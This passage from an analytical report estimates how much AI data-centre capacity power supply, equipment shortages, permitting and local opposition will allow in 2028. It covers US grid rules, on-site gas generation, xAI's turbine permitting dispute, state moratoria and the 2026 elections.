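| Installing a delivered batch of chips | Weeks to 3 months |

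The building time comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The five months after the roof is finished is Epoch AI's default when satellite images show a completed roof. The large sites Epoch AI tracks have taken from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

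Companies can do many of these jobs at the same time, such as building the substation alongside the data centre and ordering chips before either is ready. They can also open a campus one building at a time. But servers can't run without both power and cooling, so the start date depends on which job finishes last.

The fastest builders save time by starting with an existing building. Elon Musk's company xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 for its Colossus 2 data centre and had about 200 MW of cooling on site by late August. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build the same amount.

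Delivered chips sit idle if any of the other work on a data centre runs late. Buyers order chips many months ahead, and the chips may arrive on time at a site that is still waiting for a transformer. Faulty hardware adds to the delay. Patel estimated that technicians have to remove about 15 per cent of newly installed Blackwell chips, either to plug them back in or to return them to the manufacturer.

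### Connecting to the grid

In its request, the developer tells the utility how much power the site will need and when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then study whether the grid could supply that much at peak demand, even if a line or power plant failed. If it couldn't, they list the upgrades it needs, such as a new substation or a stronger transmission line. The customer usually pays for equipment that serves only its own site. Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of wider upgrades across all their customers' bills, which is why large data centres have become a political issue.

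The dates utilities give for supplying power are unreliable. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029, because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. Utilities often pay no penalty for these delays.

Queues for grid connections contain many projects that nobody will build. Until recently a developer could apply with little money, so it made sense to request power in several places, build in one and try to sell the other sites. In late 2025 Texas was receiving requests for tens of gigawatts of data centres each month but had approved just over one gigawatt in a year, according to OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects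 totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are stuck in queues worldwide, although this includes solar farms, batteries and other power plants. Many US utilities now ask for large deposits or a promise to pay for the power even if the customer doesn't use it. These terms discourage speculators but also make it harder for small developers to build.

### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees most long-distance electricity transmission in the United States. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large users to the grid, according to Troutman Energy Report.

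On 18 December 2025 FERC ruled that the terms for data centres built beside power plants were unjust and unreasonable in PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states (BCLP, *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*). It ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including a "non-firm" one (Beveridge & Diamond, *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*). Non-firm customers accept that the operator may cut their supply when the grid is short of power. In January 2026 FERC also approved rules proposed by the Southwest Power Pool, another regional operator, for large users and the new power plants that serve them (Climate Solutions Law).

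On 18 June 2026 FERC extended the effort to all six regional operators under its authority. It ordered each to justify or change its rules for large users, and to reply by 17 August on five areas of reform, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms*. The action covers users of 20 MW or more and would make them pay more of the cost of upgrades (Energy Central's *FERC Large Load Interconnection Action* (2026)). Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that separate orders carry less risk of lawsuits than a national rule. But they leave each region with its own terms, and disputes continue. By August Microsoft was contesting the terms for its planned data centres in Wisconsin, and another developer had accused a Chicago utility of using its monopoly to block a project, according to Utility Dive (2026).

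Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority, and has gone further. Under rules in force since July 2026, a data centre can connect at a larger size than the transmission lines could supply if it builds its own generators and accepts a limit on what it draws from the grid. A 1,000 MW site, for example, might never draw more than 100 MW. A data centre without its own generators can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator cut its demand when transmission lines are full.

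The new rules will help companies use existing power plants and lines more fully. They can't shorten the wait for a transformer, so their effect on capacity opening in 2028 will probably be modest.

### Why the US grid is running short

Grid operators count only the part of a new power plant's capacity that they can depend on when supply is tightest. That is most of a gas plant's capacity but often little of a solar farm's, since demand may peak after sunset. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US companies to add more than 20 GW each of solar panels and batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas plants in both 2026 and 2027. Together with other sources, that comes to about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by 2030. Factories and other new customers need some of this capacity.

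US data centres grew by more than this in 2026, about 21 GW by the same forecast. This was possible largely because the grid still had spare capacity, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect to run out in 2027. PJM is already short. Its auction for 2027–28 secured about 134 GW, roughly 6.5 GW below its reliability target.

Existing plants could supply far more if data centres used less power at peak times. Researchers at Duke University calculated that new users could add nearly 100 GW to the US grid if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.5 per cent, as Mother Jones (2025) reported. This is equivalent to switching off completely for about 44 hours a year, and each cut would last less than three hours on average. Patel thinks that batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free 20 per cent of the US grid, or about 200 GW.

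Both figures describe what the grid could carry, and neither is a forecast for 2028. Grid operators would have to include data centres in their daily planning, and data-centre companies would have to sign contracts that allow power interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who include Patel, expect these changes to happen slowly.

### Generating power on site

Many companies have stopped waiting and are building their own power plants. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Nearly all of it comes from natural gas:

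| Equipment | Size of one unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty gas turbine | About 400 MW | Uses the least fuel when paired with a steam turbine | Slow to build, with delivery dates after 2030 |
| Small gas turbine, including converted jet engines | Tens of MW, up to about 115 MW | Converted jet engines reach full power within minutes | Uses more fuel, and utilities want it too |
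| Reciprocating engine | 0.5 to 20 MW | Many manufacturers, with output rising quickly | Needs many electricians |
| Fuel cell | Small modules, combined by the hundred | Little air pollution and few scarce trades | Nobody has run one at gigawatt scale |
| Solar panels with batteries | Any | No fuel or pipeline | Needs much more equipment for steady power |

A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders, like a truck engine. A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Their combined capacity is over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The extra capacity powers cooling and makes up for engines that are out of service.

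AI data centres are difficult to power without a grid, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. In one case the IEA examined, demand in a block of a training data centre jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, according to New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*. Gas turbines can't respond that fast, and rapid swings wear out their shafts. xAI had this problem at its first Memphis site and installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

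An off-grid site that depends entirely on solar panels, batteries or fuel cells may fail to disconnect a short circuit unless it adds special machines. Circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current, but solar panels, batteries and fuel cells connect through power electronics, which supply at most about twice their normal current.

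On-site power plants have become cheaper to design because AI companies now accept more interruptions. Operators traditionally designed data centres to be available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Meta designs many of its AI sites for 99 per cent availability, which allows up to 88 hours, and without backup generators.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment for AI, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Only about 3 GW of computing equipment will run on such power by the end of the year. The IEA is more sceptical. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that on-site gas will power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, and estimates that a reliable plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the demand it serves. Earlier in 2026 it found 70 GW of proposals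 but only 5.6 GW under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary.

Firm orders are better evidence than proposals, since buyers have paid deposits. But some buyers have ordered turbines without a data centre to power, and hope to sell their places in the queue. The outcome will probably be above the IEA's range and well below what the order book would allow if every project ran on time.

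### Turbines, transformers and electricians

Gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. *The IEA Weighs in* gives five years for turbines and two to three for transformers. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and Holbrook and colleagues report that the earliest available delivery dates are now after 2030. One buyer paid 46 per cent more than the original price, all costs included, to take over another buyer's earlier delivery date.

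Turbine makers have been slow to build factories because they expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that didn't last. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that a turbine factory pays off only if demand continues for decades. Engine makers are expanding faster. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

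On-site generation doesn't avoid the shortage of electrical equipment. A plant made up of hundreds of engines still needs transformers and switchgear (the switches and breakers that control and protect circuits), and so does the data centre next to it. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers had been so hard to get that the company almost considered assembling its own.

Labour is the other common shortage. The 1.2 GW site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that ratio, 40 GW of sites would need about 170,000 people, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians for all its buildings and factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that data-centre builders will be 288,000 workers short in 2027.

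Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple and developers to move much of the work into factories, many of them in Asia. Prefabrication can cut on-site work by about 63 per cent and licensed electricians' hours by about 85 per cent, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Those savings would close much of the gap, but many developers will be using these methods for the first time.

### How much electricity data centres use

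Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent. Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh by 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, with AI-focused use tripling. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the projection to about 1,000 TWh and attributed three quarters of the increase to AI facilities, Asianet Newsable reported.

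A terawatt-hour measures energy used over time, while a gigawatt measures the rate of use. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running constantly uses 8.76 TWh a year:

average power in GW = TWh per year × 1,000 ÷ 8,760

The 485 TWh used in 2025 equals an average of 55 GW, and 1,000 TWh a year would equal 114 GW. Capacity has to be higher than the average because chips aren't always busy and sites keep some power in reserve. If data centres draw 65 per cent of their capacity on average, the increase in AI's electricity use to 2030 would need about 68 GW of new capacity.

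The IEA's projected increase to 2030 looks too low. The AI chips sold in 2026 need 33 GW. Even if companies buy only 1.5 times as much computing power in 2027, those chips will need about 38 GW (33 million H100e × 1.5 × 0.77 kW, since newer chips use less power per H100e). Those two years of sales would use up the IEA's whole increase. The agency's estimate for 2025 fits chip sales better, so the problem is probably its assumption that bottlenecks will soon slow growth. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) is similarly cautious, forecasting just over 100 GW of new data centres in five years out of more than 200 GW announced.

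Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Sales data suggest that companies opened roughly 26 GW more during 2026, bringing the total to about 56 GW. The largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, had 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Abilene 824 MW. The five largest sites under construction should reach a combined 9.1 GW by 2028, not counting cooling.

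Nobody publishes a complete count of the data-centre capacity under construction. Early in 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate found that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was being built, according to Briefly's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (2026). Builders can still finish a site in 2027 if they start it during 2026, so the capacity that opens in 2027 should be well above 6.3 GW.

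### Whether power or chips set the limit

Patel argues that power won't stop the growth of AI because it is a small part of the cost of computing. He estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50. An H100 draws about 1.8 kW, including its share of the power used by servers and cooling, so his estimate implies a starting price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents, doubling the price would add 14 cents an hour, or 10 per cent.

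Expensive power plants change the result little. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers could pay up to $3,500. For one H100 the difference is:

1.8 kW × $2,000 = $3,600, or about 8 cents an hour over five years

At the $2.40 an hour that some AI companies have paid in rent, the owner would still make a good profit.

An on-site power plant for a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, while a gigawatt of computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. The plant therefore pays for itself if it lets the data centre open five or six months sooner. Holbrook and colleagues estimate a payback time of 20 days, but they assume that a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, which few companies could achieve.

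Epoch AI also considers power less of a bottleneck than most people think, and TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that wafers were scarcer. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by contrast, describes a severe near-term shortage of electricity. The evidence for this view comes from places where money hasn't solved the problem quickly. In January 2025 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, spoke of expanding the Abilene campus to 20 buildings. People involved later told The Information that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. Patel himself said that some cloud companies were delivering less computing power than they had promised because data centres were late.

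The cost argument shows that AI companies will pay for power, but not that suppliers can deliver it in time. When every buyer is willing to pay double for a turbine, the price rises years before production does. Patel's stronger argument is that there are many more ways to get power than to get advanced chips. If turbines are sold out, a developer can buy engines, and Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers that have won large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. An AI company that can't get HBM has almost no alternative.

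So Patel is probably right about 2026, when chip sales grew about 2.5-fold and suppliers of wafers and memory couldn't meet demand. His case is weaker for 2028, because by then the grid's spare capacity will be gone and on-site power will have to grow from about 3 GW to tens of gigawatts.

### Delays in actual projects

In early 2026 many news outlets reported an estimate by Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centres due that year would be late or cancelled. Sightline had found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026. According to Gadget Review's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Face Delays or Cancellations*, Sightline's full list had 140 projects totalling 16 GW, and 26 per cent of projects had run late in 2025.

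In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim and argue for checking every project's filings. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, expected the United States alone to add 21 GW in 2026, more than the combined capacity of all the projects on Sightline's list. Unlike SemiAnalysis, Sightline compares announcements with visible construction, so it counts a speculative project as delayed even if nobody had ordered chips for it.

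Records of individual sites show delays of months:

| Site | Earlier date | Latest date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | About 1.15 GW in November 2026, including cooling |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Complete by September 2027 | Complete in the second quarter of 2028 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Gas pipeline in August 2026 | First gas in April or May 2027 |

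The earlier date for Fairwater is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Project Jupiter, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has also had trouble with its air permit, so even the new date is doubtful. These projects are among the best funded in the world, and smaller developers may do worse.

If planned openings grow by 40 per cent a year and every project runs six months late, companies open about 16 per cent less capacity each year than they planned. This shortfall is much smaller than the half that headlines suggested. The IEA reached a similar figure in 2025, when it estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 per cent of the capacity planned by 2030.

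### The Gulf, Europe and China

China has the least trouble with electricity. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in a year when the United States added 51 GW (Ma, *AI's bottleneck is power*). Rui Ma, founder of a media company that covers Chinese technology, wrote on X after touring China's AI centres that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which generate less than their rated capacity on average. But Chinese chips made in 2028 should need only about 4 GW, so China could power many more chips than it can make or buy.

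Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 GW of AI data centres would use about half of the power France generates and 90 per cent of the power Britain generates. British developers have proposed sites that would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Most of these sites will never open. *Europe 2031* projects that Europe's AI capacity will grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031, or about 4 GW a year.

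The Gulf states have plenty of gas and have announced very large sites, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. War is the main risk to these sites. The IEA reports that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones, and Epoch AI expects a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz to disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The Gulf is therefore unlikely to make up for a large shortfall in the United States by 2028.

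### What power and construction would allow in 2028

The capacity that could open in 2028, outside China, comes from four sources:

| Source | Capacity opening in 2028, including cooling (GW) |
|---|---|
| New dependable capacity on the US grid | 12 |
| Flexible connections to the US grid | 5 |
| On-site power in the United States | 18 |
| Europe, the Gulf and other countries | 11 |
| Total | 46 |

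The first figure is based on data centres getting about 70 per cent of the dependable capacity that US power companies are expected to add that year. The figure for flexible connections is a guess based on the slow start of the new rules. If on-site power plants have to be 40 per cent larger than demand, 75 GW of equipment can supply about 54 GW of data centres, and a third of that might start up in 2028. Other countries would have to double the capacity they open each year, from about 5 GW in 2026 to about 10 GW, and their announced projects would allow this.

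SemiAnalysis' forecast gives a slightly higher total. It has US data centres adding 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, which implies about 42 GW in 2028 if additions grow at a constant rate. If additions in the rest of the world also double between 2026 and 2028, annual global additions rise from 26 GW to 52 GW. Power alone might allow more, because the forecast also accounts for chip supply.

A reasonable central estimate is that about 50 GW of data-centre capacity will open in 2028. Chips start running about a quarter after they are sold, and companies will be opening sites slightly faster by then, so the corresponding estimate for chips sold in 2028 is 55 GW.

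On-site power is the largest uncertainty. If it grows only as fast as the top of the IEA's range, the estimate falls to about 35 GW. If on-site plants add 30 GW in 2028 and flexible connections add 15 GW, the estimate rises to about 75 GW.

The best estimate is that power and construction will allow 55 GW of chips in 2028, with a range of 35 to 75 GW. Memory and logic wafers would each allow 70 GW, so about a fifth of the chips that factories could make that year might have no powered data centre to run in.

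## Permits and local opposition

A large data centre in the United States needs permission from a city or county, from the state and sometimes from a federal agency. Until 2026 getting these permits usually delayed projects by a few months. In 2026 New York, Oregon and Texas stopped issuing some permits, and hundreds of cities and counties paused new projects.

### The permits a site needs

| Permission | Who grants it | Typical time |
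|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City or county | A few months to more than a year |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State environmental agency, or a local one in some areas | Several months, or a year or more for a major source of pollution |
| Stormwater, wastewater and water supply | State agency and local water utility | Weeks for a standard construction permit, months for a large water supply |
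| Filling in wetlands | US Army Corps of Engineers | About two months under a general permit, up to a year or more for an individual one |
| Interstate gas pipeline | FERC | About two months for a simple project, over a year for a full review |
| Environmental review, where federal land or money is involved | The federal agency in charge | Up to one year for a short review, two for a full one |

Developers can apply for most of these permits at the same time. Many sites need no federal permit, so residents who want to stop a project usually fight the zoning decision.

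Sites with their own gas plants also depend heavily on getting an air permit. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, generally counts as a major source. Its owner must install the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on local air quality. Developers try to stay just under the limit, but this can backfire.

Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the permitting of Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, through its filings. In November 2025 the developer applied for two separate gas plants, each with an emissions limit just below 250 tons. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026. In April Oracle dropped the gas turbines and applied to use fuel cells instead,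 which would emit about 37 tons.

The fuel cells still need gas. A state office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May FERC opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029. The new date may be too pessimistic if gas arrives in spring 2027, as now planned.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

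xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed its turbines first and dealt with the permits later. It opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, before the local utility could supply enough power. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and argued that they needed no air permit if they stayed for less than a year. Environmental groups photographed about 35 of them in spring 2025. That July the county health department granted a permit for 15.

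xAI put the power plant for its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the plant's gas turbines would be exempt from permitting too. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

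The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. Its complaint listed at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW and potential emissions of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the limit for a major source. xAI kept adding turbines, and by July emails from regulators showed 59 without permits (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). At the end of that month, the company agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

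The US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, but the court refused on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss it. She ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi follows, and that the regulator's advice did not bind the court. In November the state's permit board upheld a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines, according to the *Mississippi Free Press* report *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

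The dispute has not visibly delayed xAI so far. Colossus 2 was the world's second-largest AI data centre by November 2026. In the lawsuit, the NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. But even after some of the power goes to cooling, 495 MW runs enough computing equipment to rent for $4 billion to $5 billion a year, so even the maximum penalty would have been cheaper than waiting.

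Companies with less money, or less friendly regulators, will find this harder to copy. Judge Brown's ruling also makes it risky to rely on the exemption for trailers. More developers will probably wait for an air permit before running turbines, which matters because on-site plants are the largest source of new power for US data centres in 2028.

### What residents object to

A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). A June poll by the research firm Heatmap Pro found the same (Fortune, 2026).

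The most common complaint is about electricity bills. Fortune cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by the end of the decade. Residents also object to noise, water use and pollution from gas generators, and to tax breaks for buildings that employ few people once built. In Texas, the tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

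### Projects cancelled, delayed and moved

Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch publish the most widely quoted counts of data center projects affected by local opposition. Heatmap Pro counts projects that developers cancelled after local opposition, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports its figures. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, also includes delays. A May 2026 Fortune article and Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) report its figures.

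| Collected by | Period | Projects | Size | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2024 | 6 | – | Cancelled after local opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 GW | Cancelled after local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |

Cancellations doubled later in the year, and developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). That would be about 2 GW of data center capacity if the sum includes chips, or 4 to 6 GW if it covers only buildings and power equipment, which cost very roughly $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt.

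All of these figures overstate the computing power lost, because they don't subtract projects that developers moved to another site. Many of the cancelled projects also had no customer, equipment or grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June that SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast for the hyperscalers' own North American sites by only about 1 per cent over six months of rising cancellations, and its forecast for leased sites by less than 5 per cent. If opposition had stopped many projects that were close to opening, both forecasts should have fallen further.

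Projects sometimes go ahead even after being rejected locally. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later.

### Local and state moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary halt to new approvals, usually to give officials time to write rules. By early November 2026, the DIGS lab at the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Local governments passed 73 of them in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The most common length is one year.

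*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported a similar total as early as June, but its count goes back to 2023 and includes permanent bans. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) listed at least 26 local measures in California since June, including some that were only proposed.

Few of these measures have delayed a project. In September SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in places with local restrictions faced delay. By October its estimate was 2.3 GW of 21 GW, with all the delayed capacity in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the other projects already had their approvals or would not need them until the moratorium ended. Many places also adopted restrictions before any developer had proposed a site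 there, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

State moratoria are more serious because they cover more land and can stop air permits. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there anyway. In July New York's governor paused environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more, according to Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*. In October Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits to data centres until July 2027.

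Texas matters most because it has close to 30 per cent of the US capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection and paused approvals for large new ones to power up. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data-centre projects. Some construction permits still got through the agency's automated system, and in October the agency suspended 17 of them and switched to paper applications.

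Analysts disagreed about how much the August pause would delay data centers. BloombergNEF thought it put 20 per cent of the US pipeline at risk of delay, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*. Kearl, in *Texas Data Center Moratorium*, an analysis for the energy-data company Enverus, argued that no serious developer would lose time, because the grid operator already collects half of the information in the audit. Kearl was writing about the audit, and the later freeze on air permits was a larger problem because it also stopped developers from building their own power plants.

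Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again after an eight-week freeze. One of the first went to a 750 MW gas plant for a SpaceX data centre.

### Federal orders, tax breaks and tariffs

The federal government has tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten their reviews of data centres that need more than 100 MW and to offer federal land for them. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But the three largest AI data centres running in November 2026 are all on private land.

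On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which streamlines federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter expects it to affect power plants more than data centres. The act leaves zoning and most air permits to local and state governments, so it can't undo their moratoria.

States spent years competing for data centres, and more than 30 of them offer tax breaks. Texas has given large projects a 20-year exemption from sales tax since 2015. In June, Governor Greg Abbott, who signed the exemption into law, called for an end to it, and 23 state senators from both parties support a repeal.

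Utilities and regulators have responded to complaints about bills by introducing special tariffs for large users. Since 2025, the utility AEP has required new data centres in Ohio above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Texas now asks developers for a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that they control the site. In late 2026, following FERC's orders in June, the regional grid operators were still deciding what share of the cost of wider grid upgrades large users must pay.

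Electricity tariffs that charge data centers for grid equipment should remove more speculative projects than real ones, because a company with customers for its computing power can afford to pay for a substation. A moratorium would stop that company too, however much it could pay.

### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and 40 went against development. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four banned data centres that use more than 25 MW.

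The elections for governor will affect more capacity. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) lists nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on new data centres. Those states hold 158.6 GW of planned data centres, including 88.4 GW in Texas, 21.9 GW in Ohio and 20.2 GW in Georgia. Most of that capacity is not scheduled to open in time to matter for 2028, and developers will never build much of it. The 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide is less exposed because the promised pauses apply to new construction.

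In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and could reimpose a freeze by directive, as Abbott did. The legislature sits until 31 May and new laws would generally take effect on 1 September, so a freeze would last four to seven months unless she reaches a deal with the Republican state senate sooner. Developers have about two months before she takes office to get the permits they still need.

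Hinojosa has since softened her tone. She told CNN that she doesn't hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen were less hopeful about a quick deal, because they thought Abbott's rush to issue permits before leaving office would push Democrats to demand a firmer stand from her.

Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a conditional moratorium on data centres, under which developers could build if they use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own power. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause all new data centre construction. Democrats also won a majority on the Georgia commission that sets the terms on which the state's main utility serves data centres.

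### Earlier limits in Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in late 2021, because it was short of power plants and lines. Data centres' share of the country's electricity use still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, as companies filled and expanded sites that already had connections. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the halt with conditions. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries to match its demand and, after a transition period, cover 80 per cent of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

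Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in July 2019 and allowed them again about a year later, with limits on power and location. In 2022 the Dutch government stopped issuing permits for the largest sites, and it has since allowed them in only two areas. Meta abandoned a large campus it had planned at Zeewolde, outside those areas.

In both countries, approved sites kept growing while new ones waited, so the limits had most of their effect years later. If American pauses work the same way, they will have little effect in 2027 but could delay many sites due in late 2028 and 2029.

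### What permits would allow in 2028

Shortly before the election, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimated that US companies would add 62 GW of capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. If every candidate who supported a pause won, the roughly 30 GW of that planned for their states would be at risk. By contrast, about three quarters of the capacity due in the leading states in 2027 was already under construction.

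Only part of the 30 GW would slip past the end of 2028. If openings are spread evenly over the year, the amount is roughly:

capacity delayed past 2028 = 30 GW × share of sites still lacking a permit × months of delay ÷ 12

If half of the sites lack a permit when a pause begins and each of those loses six months, 7.5 GW would be delayed into 2029. The delay would affect about 2 GW if a quarter lack one and lose three months, and 18 GW if 60 per cent lack one and lose a full year. Local moratoria might add 1 or 2 GW, partly in the same states. A reasonable estimate for the total is 8 GW, with a range of 3 to 20 GW.

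Other countries outside China should open about 11 GW in 2028, which brings the planned total to 73 GW. Subtracting 8 GW leaves 65 GW, which corresponds to about 70 GW of chips sold in 2028 because of the lag between sale and operation.

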